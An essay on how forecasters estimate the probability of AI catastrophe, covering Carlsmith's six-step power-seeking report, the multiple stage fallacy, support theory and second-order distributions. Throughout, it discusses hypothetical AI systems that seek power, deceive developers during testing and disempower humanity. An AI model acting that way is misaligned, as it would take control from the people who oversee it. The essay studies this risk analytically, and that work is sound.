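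FiveThirtyEight's final forecast for the 2016 US presidential election gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning. Many readers took this as a prediction that Hillary Clinton would win, and said the forecast was wrong when she lost. But a 29% chance is higher than the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. One election can't prove that 29% was the right number, but anyone who prepared only for a Clinton victory ignored an outcome that the forecast gave almost a one-in-three chance. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, but assumes survival whenever she thinks about her pension, her children's careers or the politics of 2050, is doing much the same.

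### The main line of doom

Pessimists can fall into the same habit. Many argue from one main scenario, in which somebody builds a system far more intelligent than people, the system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests, and it takes control because control helps with almost any goal. They call this the default outcome and ask anyone who disagrees to explain how humanity survives.

The forecaster with ninety variants of survival would do badly in that debate. Whichever variant she described, the pessimist could truthfully reply that it was very unlikely, even though the chance of survival was 90%. If he concluded that survival itself was unlikely, he would repeat the error in the lottery paradox, this time about survival instead of catastrophe.

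A more careful pessimist argues that once AI systems greatly outmatch people, most scenarios end in catastrophe, so the details of any one scenario hardly matter. This is a claim about the total probability of many scenarios, not just the most likely one, and it could justify a high estimate. But it needs evidence that the survival scenarios are unlikely even when taken together, and the fact that they are hard to picture isn't enough to show that.

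Another complaint is that pessimists ignore outcomes between extinction and utopia. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an essay by an AI optimist of sorts, describes a story common on LessWrong, an online forum where many arguments about AI risk first appeared. In that story, a very powerful AI arrives fairly soon. If people have solved alignment, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. A graph of how good the future might be would then have two tall peaks, near zero and near the maximum, with very little between them. The essay presents this story as a simplification and does not attribute it to any particular thinker.

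Its author expects something more like the present, a compromise between many people and groups. He thinks weaker AI systems will have changed the world, and made it more resilient, before anyone builds a system capable of disempowering humanity. AI abilities may also stay uneven, so an AI could be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything else. He expects both alignment and trade with AI systems to be easier than pessimists expect, but he doubts that humanity will pursue the most ambitious plans for a perfect future. He calls this list of reasons "quick and dirty", and it gives little evidence for them.

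A forecast can reasonably have two peaks. If control of the future passes to one system at one moment, the outcome will depend heavily on that system's goals, and middling results may be rare. It is fair to criticize people whose forecasts have two peaks only because they started with two scenarios. Someone who has considered a gradual transition and judged it unlikely can defend the two peaks.

Including futures between the worst and the best doesn't necessarily make the outlook better. Suppose one person gives a worthless future a 10% chance and the best possible future a 90% chance. Another gives a worthless future only a 2% chance, but expects the remaining 98% to be four-fifths as good as the best. The second person has a lower p(doom) but expects an average of about 78% of the best possible value, compared with 90% for the first. A middling future in which people lived comfortably but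 had permanently lost control would also count as an existential catastrophe.

### Is every particular future remote?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that we shouldn't worry much about AI doom because every specific future is unlikely. He says nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come, and he thinks nobody, not even experts, is good at predicting what a radical technology will do beyond the short term.

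This is good evidence against detailed forecasts but weaker evidence against broad ones. An observer early in the Industrial Revolution could not have described the world of 1950, but might reasonably have expected industrialized countries to dominate those without industry. "AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity" is a broad prediction, even though the stories people tell to support it are detailed.

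Cowen infers "radical agnosticism" from the failure of past forecasts, a position in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He argues that intelligent people still talk themselves into alarm because destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. The longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the harder it becomes to see how everything will fit together, while disaster can be described with just a "boom!" On this view, long arguments make people more pessimistic without making them better informed.

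So far the argument is plausible, and it applies well to pessimists who demand a complete account of how humanity would survive. But Cowen then treats existential catastrophe as a single future, when it is a category containing many specific ones. He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and says that its being on a par with those other futures should not impress anyone. Imagine a list of 100 equally specific futures, each with a 1% chance. All of them are distant, but Cowen's premises are compatible with three of them ending in catastrophe or with sixty.

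In the rest of his essay, which is about what to do, he argues that the long period of calm most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option. He adds that AI could bring immense benefits and that delay might leave the lead to China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. These arguments could justify going ahead at a given level of risk, but they are not evidence that the risk is low.

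Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared). The safe uncertainty fallacy is to argue that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore will be fine. Alexander had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three interpretations of it on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

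Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so people should assume AI won't either unless there is strong evidence that it will. Alexander answers that there is no record of AI systems smarter than humans, just as there is none of alien starships. The risk comes out near 0% if you count a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and near 100% if you count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human-like one. The second count is doubtful, since a species can disappear by evolving into its successor without being killed off. But Alexander only needs to show that choosing between such counts takes an argument, and Cowen doesn't give one.

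Or Cowen may mean that catastrophe is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or uranium traders, or they might be long dead or interested only in Venus. If death is one of a hundred such possibilities, it would seem to have a 1% chance, and anyone who thought of another hundred could reduce that to 0.5%. Alexander objects that this assumes every possibility is equally specific and equally likely. He gives the example of aliens whose religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, which is obviously more specific and less likely than the others. The argument repeats the mistake in the forecaster's list of ninety variants and adds another by giving catastrophe the same probability as each variant.

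The last possibility is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, when nobody had studied whether it did. He also asks what number Cowen has in mind, since "distant possibility" could mean 1%, 10% or 33%. Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%, so he thought survival was twice as likely as extinction and still considered the danger enormous.

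Part of his reply has the weakness he finds in Cowen. He writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%, but that follows only if the possibilities are divided into "true" and "false". If the forecaster ignored everything she knew and gave equal shares to her nine scenarios, she would put catastrophe at five-ninths, or 56%. If she gave equal shares to ninety variants of survival and one catastrophe, she would put it at 1.1%. Ignorance alone is no reason to choose one of these numbers over the others.

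Real estimates show traces of this problem. Fox and Clemen found in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever categories the questioner happens to list. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. The wording of a question can also change which categories it implies. For example, people lean towards one in two when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but towards one in seven when asked whether next week's hottest day will be Sunday.

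Part of Cowen's case still holds. Detailed stories about AI deserve little credence, and long arguments deserve suspicion because each uncertain step lowers the chance that the conclusion follows. People who can't imagine how things turn out well should allow for solutions that nobody has thought of yet. Uncertainty is also a good reason to distrust a p(doom) of 95%, but it is a reason to distrust 0.1% too, because either figure takes a lot of knowledge to justify.

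Two months after the essay, Cowen argued on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast that the worriers need to make a more convincing case, according to the episode description Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). This more modest demand is fair, but it is hard to combine with radical agnosticism, because no case could be convincing enough if arguments about the long-term future are worthless.

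### What fills the other 98%?

If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at only 2%, people who are more worried may ask what happens in the other 98%. Someone with a low estimate may expect AI to become far more intelligent than people, yet have no explanation of who would then be in charge or why the systems would keep serving human interests.

She doesn't have to give a complete list of the ways people might survive, and "people survive in some way I haven't foreseen" is a legitimate entry. A passenger can be more than 98% sure that her flight will land safely without being able to describe the weather, the route or the pilot's decisions. But the passenger can rely on the safety record of millions of flights. Superintelligence has no such record, so confidence in survival has to come from reasons, such as doubt that anyone will build it soon or trust that smaller accidents will lead to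 strict laws. It is fair to ask for those reasons, and equally fair to ask someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% why almost every way of surviving would fail.

Writing out the survival scenarios can also change the total probability of catastrophe, because some of them may turn out to be catastrophes. The forecaster's leading scenario was that people keep powerful AI under control. When she describes it in detail, she may realise that in some versions people remain officially in charge but depend on AI for their politics, economy and culture, and can no longer change course. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. If she gives these versions 5 of the scenario's 40 percentage points and regards the loss of control as permanent and severe, her estimate of existential catastrophe rises from 10% to 15%, even though her beliefs about extinction haven't changed.

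Lists can also bias estimates. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a possibility into its parts usually raises the probability people give it, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who all read the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and their average for the last was 50%. The other half had a list that also named three diagnoses, including appendicitis, that the first list had left under "none of the above". This group gave those three diagnoses and the remaining "none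 of the above" a total of 69% on average, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

The longer list may have improved the doctors' estimates by reminding them of illnesses they had overlooked. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. In Tel Aviv, 52 expert physicians each estimated the chance of just one of four outcomes for a man with a heart attack: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. Doctors already know that all four are possible, yet the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When the team gave 149 medical students only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People seem to give too much weight to the outcomes a question specifies and too little to those it leaves vague.

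Fintan Costello and Paul Watts's *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on people paying special attention to what is specified. It suggests that people estimate probabilities by recalling cases and sometimes misremember them at random. If someone misremembers one case in twenty, a kind of event that makes up 2% of cases will seem to make up 6.8%, because far more ordinary cases are mistaken for the rare kind than the reverse. The estimates for five such kinds would add up to 34%. If the five were judged as a single category, with a true share of 10%, the estimate would be 14%, and the estimate for the remaining 90% of cases would be 86%. As in the experiments, the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, while the estimates for two complementary categories still add up to 100%. Nobody can recall past extinctions by AI,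 so the model can't apply literally here, but random errors in judging very small chances could have a similar effect.

Either explanation would account for some of the odd results in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers gave catastrophe a higher probability when the question specified loss of control as the cause, and a lower one when they had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. Support theory predicts both changes, because the first question was more specific about the catastrophe and the second about the alternatives.

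This makes it awkward to persuade people with a list of routes. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe 2% overall, then reads five stories and gives each route 2%. Her answers now contradict each other, since the routes add up to 10%. A worried listener will say that the list revealed a risk she had overlooked, while a sceptical one will say that it inflated her estimates. She has to change something to be consistent, but consistency doesn't determine whether she should raise the total or lower the parts. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail and to unpack the alternatives to a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. For AI, that would mean describing the ways people might survive as carefully as the ways they might die, then making all the probabilities add up to 100%.

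## How do step-by-step arguments arrive at 2%?

Describing catastrophe as a list of separate routes tends to raise people's estimates of it. Describing a single route as a series of steps tends to lower them. Many low estimates come from naming the steps that must all happen, giving each a probability and multiplying. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

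Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that companies build dangerous AI systems, a 50% chance that people lose control of the systems if they are built, and a 50% chance that the loss of control is permanent if it happens. Multiplying these gives her a 20% estimate of catastrophe by this route, although she considers no step unlikely.

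### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step argument is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He considers only systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

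| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
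| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% lower the total most. One concerns the difficulty of alignment, which Carlsmith finds hard to judge. With current machine learning, developers search for systems that perform well, but they don't directly choose or understand the systems' goals, so he expects perfect alignment to be very hard. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he expects testing to expose many problems unless the system deceives its developers. The other 40% is for the step from a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. People might still get the problem under control after damage on that scale.

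In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. The revised report keeps the original figures for the steps, but modest changes to them would be enough to bring the total above 10%. For example, raising the two 40% steps to 60% and 55% gives 10.6%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Five obstacles and 2.6%

Some step-by-step arguments list obstacles that must all fail for a catastrophe to happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence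 Research Institute, quotes the blogger's figures in a reply. Each figure is conditional on the obstacles above it having failed.

| Obstacle | Chance that it prevents catastrophe | Chance that it fails | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
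| Near-misses lead people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The blogger adds two calculations to show how quickly doubts compound. If each obstacle has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it is about a third. Reaching 90% overall would require a probability of about 98% for each failure, and it is hard to be that sure of five different claims about a technology that doesn't exist yet. At 50% each, the overall chance is 3%, close to the blogger's own answer.

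The blogger's 2.6% reflects both how dangerous the technology is and how people respond to it. The book's claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so Harms argues that much of the safety the blogger expects from bans is not evidence against that claim. If nobody stops the technology, the first and fourth obstacles no longer apply, and the blogger's other figures multiply to 7.2% (30% × 30% × 80%).

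### Steps that rise and fall together

A step-by-step argument needs the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened, but forecasters can easily supply unconditional probabilities instead. If a forecaster considers each of five steps to catastrophe 50% likely on its own, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose she says 50% because she doesn't know what kind of world she lives in. It is equally likely to be "hard", in which case each step has a 90% chance, or "easy", in which case each has a 10% chance. Every step is still 50% likely on its own, but the chance of all five is

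½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The multiplication rule gives the same answer if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps happened. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that the world is hard, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. The third step then has an 89% chance, and the last two have about 90% each. If she instead assigns 50% to every step, she underestimates the risk by a factor of more than nine.

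Correlation can also make a total too high when the steps are given unconditional probabilities. If early accidents frighten people into being careful, later steps become less likely once the earlier ones have happened. The blogger's fourth obstacle depends on this kind of reaction.

Yudkowsky named the general problem in 2016, in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Silver hadn't allowed for the fact that a candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than people thought at the start.

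Yudkowsky finds three faults in such arguments. People fail to update on earlier steps, and they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so almost anything looks unlikely once they divide it into enough steps. He has never used the method, and *Multiple stage fallacy*, an Alignment Forum entry, quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

One nomination is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Most candidates lose, and a 2% estimate for one of the losers, reached the same way, would have looked sound. According to the Alignment Forum entry itself, a low forecast for Trump may have been reasonable in 2015, and the error was in Silver's figures for the later stages.

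Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and replied that at each step he had explicitly assumed the other obstacles had failed. Harms doubts that he managed to do so. To support the third figure, on better alignment methods, Bentham's Bulldog cites training by reward and training in many environments, but that step is supposed to assume such training has already failed. Harms suggests merging the second and third obstacles into one with a 91% chance of success. The total would stay the same, but a single figure of 91% would show more clearly than two of 70% how confident Bentham's Bulldog is that someone will solve alignment.

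Harms also splits the near-miss obstacle into five steps. For a near miss to save humanity, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. Using that instead of the blogger's 60% would raise his total to 4.4%. But Harms is using the technique he criticizes, and his steps are correlated too, because a scare big enough to unite the world's governments would also make a lasting ban more likely.

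### Does catastrophe or survival need everything to go right?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined Carlsmith's answer. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each of n steps about 50% will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's six-step estimate was 5%. His own three-step version, 65% × 35% × 20%, also came to about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so the match is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

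Soares also objects to Carlsmith's choice of which outcome to divide into steps. Carlsmith assumes catastrophe requires all six of his steps, so humanity survives if any one fails. Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right. For example, he supposes it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Moderate uncertainty about each step therefore produces a low risk estimate if the steps lead to catastrophe and a high one if they lead to survival.

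Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three. For example, it could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community could solve the problem if it were easy. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance if at least one is missing. The total chance of survival is then 46%, about twice the result of multiplying the three probabilities. Multiplying probabilities gives the full chance of an outcome only if the outcome needs every step, and this condition applies to Carlsmith's own argument too.

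In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and gave a longer list of things that need to go right. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to align its system before others catch up, researchers need to foresee every lethal problem, and managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. He concedes that success at one of these can make up for failure at another, and that a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the rest. Adding more items to the list therefore can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

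After this concession, his estimate rests mainly on his low opinion of human institutions, and the length of the list adds little support. As evidence for that opinion, he cites the American government's response to COVID-19. A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list also assumes, without stating it, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

Survival can also be split into too many steps. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% feels cautious. Multiplied together, those yearly chances imply a 63% chance of extinction, which comes almost entirely from a figure the person never thought through.

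A single step can also cover many separate chances for disaster. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's wording leads readers to consider whether a particular system would disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys such a system. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. A reader who imagined one typical developer could easily give much too low a figure.

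### Why multiply at all?

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so an estimate that uses it can only be wrong if the inputs are wrong or if it includes steps that the outcome doesn't need. People who don't multiply can make the opposite mistake and estimate too high. Ten independent steps at 90% each have only a 35% chance of all happening, which people can easily miss when every step looks safe. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people reportedly fail to multiply in such cases. In everyday life, getting through several stages is usually a reason to expect success at the next, and people may carry that expectation over to steps that are independent.

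In his report, Carlsmith acknowledges most of the dangers of his method, but he points out that using fewer steps, or guessing the total directly, can hide how much has to happen. In his replies to Soares, he argues that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Refusing to multiply the probabilities there would be a mistake. Where a common cause links the steps, he recommends making that cause a step of its own. For Trump's nomination, this would have meant first asking how likely he was to be a very effective campaigner. The forecaster with the hard and easy worlds can do the same by multiplying within each world and then averaging the results.

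A chain also shows where people disagree. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's report, and he collected the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he later expanded. The table compares six reviewers' probabilities with his original ones. It has a column for each of his six steps and a final column for each person's overall estimate, which some did not get by multiplying the step probabilities.

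| Reviewer | APS systems possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
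| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. The engineer thinks this very likely but expects people to correct problems before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. If it became certain that developers could build APS systems, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's only 2.5%. Changing Wallace's mind would therefore take evidence about the pace of AI progress, while changing the engineer's would take evidence about how well people respond to warnings.

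Thorstad's estimate is about one in five million, mostly because two of his figures are very low. He has since expanded on one of his doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that nobody has established instrumental convergence in a strong enough form to show that AI systems will seek power over people. If he is right, confident pessimists lose an important argument. But a claim can be true even if nobody has argued for it well, so this criticism alone doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

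The table also suggests that multiplication can pull estimates down. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. Superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 put the chance that all six steps happen at 1%, but their median figures for the separate steps multiply to only 0.2%. Neither gap proves this, since the superforecasters' figures are group medians and Kokotajlo may have included other routes to catastrophe. Still, comparing the product with a direct estimate is a quick check, and a large gap is a reason to recheck both.

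### Routes outside the chain

Even if every step's probability is correct, a step-by-step argument gives only the probability of catastrophe by one route. A full estimate has to include the chance of catastrophe by any other route.

Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that lacks one of his three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he told Soares that he doubts they make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI against other people. Lifland's six figures multiply to 30%, but he predicted about 35% to 40% for existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

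The omission matters much more for the 2.6%. Harms lists several routes that the five obstacles don't cover, including a human using an obedient superintelligence to commit a horrific act, and people gradually losing out to AI systems without a sudden takeover. Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse about 8%, three times as much as the route in his chain. If the two don't overlap, his total is about 10.6%. That is about twice the typical AI researcher's answer of 5% in the 2023 survey, which asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI by any route. Comparing only his 2.6% with the survey makes him look more optimistic than the typical researcher because it leaves out misuse.

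## What is a probability distribution over the probability itself?

Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried different values for his six steps. Someone that unsure might prefer to give a range, such as "my p(doom) is 10% to 90%", instead of a single figure. Or she might draw a curve over every value from 0% to 100%, highest where she thinks the right value most likely lies. Such a curve is a probability distribution over a probability, which statisticians call a second-order distribution.

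The idea is clearest with an urn of 100 balls, some of them red. The share of red balls is a fact about the urn, and someone who hasn't seen inside can assign a probability to each possible share. AI catastrophe has no equivalent fact, so it isn't obvious what people are unsure about when they give a range for its probability.

### What a range can mean

She may have several models of the world in mind. For example, she might put the risk at 10% if alignment is easy and 90% if it is hard. Her range then describes how much the risk depends on a fact she doesn't know, much like the share of red balls.

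Or she may be predicting her own future opinion. She expects that after five more years of watching how AI systems behave, her estimate will be somewhere between 10% and 90%. This often goes together with having several models, because finding out whether alignment is easy would change her estimate. But if nobody can find that out before the outcome, her models can differ widely without her estimate changing.

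A range can also express reluctance to commit. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a bettor who would bet on a claim at odds that imply 1%, and against it at odds that imply 10%, but would take neither side in between. The bettor might leave this gap because another person's eagerness to bet is evidence that he knows something the bettor doesn't. This is a good reason to be cautious with strangers who offer bets, but a government choosing a safety policy has no such opponent. Some theorists would keep the range anyway and replace the single probability with a pair of numbers, called belief and plausibility.

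A distribution over a probability means little until the person who drew it says which unknown fact it is about. For example, she might draw one for the chance that a tossed coin lands heads. If it is about whether the coin is fair, and she knows the coin is fair, it has a single spike at 50%. If it is about exactly how the coin will leave the thrower's hand, which would settle how it lands, it has two spikes, at 0% and 100%. Both distributions describe the same belief about the toss. She could also draw a p(doom) of 50% either way, depending on which fact she imagines finding out.

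### Why a single decision needs only the mean

Suppose she gives half her credence to a mild world, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and half to a dangerous world, where it is 40%. She is offered a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens, assuming again that somebody could collect. The ticket is worth 10 cents in the mild world and $40 in the dangerous one. She doesn't know which world she is in, so the ticket is worth the average to her, $20.05. Someone who was certain that the risk is 20.05% would pay the same.

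As with any conditional estimates, she multiplies the risk in each world by that world's probability and adds up the results:

50% × 0.1% + 50% × 40% = 20.05%

This is the mean of her curve. If a catastrophe would cause the same loss L in every world, her expected loss is L times that mean, however wide the curve is.

Other averages are poor guides here. Her curve has no useful median, because every number between 0.1% and 40% has half her credence on each side. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two values, is 2%. If she treated that as her credence, she would be willing to sell the $100 ticket for $3. She could expect to gain $2.90 in the mild world and lose $37 in the dangerous one, an average loss of about $17.

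The rule applies to one bet or decision at a time, and it is easy to misuse when a risk recurs. Suppose 0.1% and 40% were yearly risks. If she used the mean of about 20% for every year, she would give humanity an 11% chance of lasting ten years. The correct chance is about 50%, because humanity would almost certainly survive the decade if the yearly risk were 0.1% and almost certainly not if it were 40%. Each year of survival would also be evidence for the lower risk. For a bet on the whole decade, the mean of the two ten-year risks is enough.

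### What the spread still tells you

Someone unsure which of the two worlds we are in and someone certain the probability is 20% should make the same bets today, but they should respond differently to new information. Reliable evidence that the world is mild would lower the first person's estimate to 0.1% and leave the second person's at 20%.

A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she would already have a reason to change it. This limits how much she can expect her estimate to move. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that someone at 0.1% can't give herself more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%, because a greater chance would by itself push the average over 0.1%. By the same reasoning, someone at 20% could give herself up to a 50%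 chance of reaching 40%.

The spread also helps to show how much research is worth. Suppose one person is certain that the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, while another thinks it is equally likely to be about 40% or 0.1%. The catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 10 would completely prevent it. Both people expect to lose about 20 without the precaution, so both buy it. Now suppose a study could reveal the true risk. The second person would still buy the precaution if the risk were 40%, but if it were 0.1% she would skip it and accept an expected loss of 0.1. Her average cost would fall from 10 to about 5, so the study is worth up to about 5 units to her. It is worth nothing to the first person, who is certain of the risk and would buy the precaution anyway.

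A wide curve doesn't guarantee that research is valuable. If the precaution cost only 0.05 units, she would buy it in either world and wouldn't need the study. The study also has to be feasible and finish before the decision.

### Do we probably live in a low-risk world?

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates used a distribution over p(doom) to argue that most people who worry about AI overestimate the risk. He wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

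His method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of suitable planets that develop life.

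Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they repeatedly drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

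They then applied the idea to published estimates of the seven real factors. They picked one value at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The resulting numbers of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below one. A few enormous values accounted for most of the mean, so it did not indicate whether other civilisations exist.

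Bates did the same for AI. He adapted Carlsmith's steps by assuming that artificial general intelligence exists and excluding cases where people deliberately give it a catastrophic task. He then asked readers of three websites that often discuss AI risk for the probability of each of six steps. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their average answers for the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, and when Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

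Next he picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of all 5,000 products, calculated from their odds.

Bates is right that low products are common because a low answer affects the product more than a high one can. Five steps at 90% and one at 2% multiply to 1.2%. Raising the other five to 100%, the maximum, would bring the product only to 2%.

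The plain mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%, and a person who accepts the simulation should use that figure, rather than 1.6%, for a bet or a decision. If half the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, the other half must average more than 16% for the mean to be that high.

The analogy with aliens fails here. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know the chance that the number of civilisations is zero, which is hard to infer from the average number. In their toy example, uncertainty changed the chance of an empty galaxy but left the average at 100. Bates's products are already probabilities of the event he is asking about, so their average is the probability he wants.

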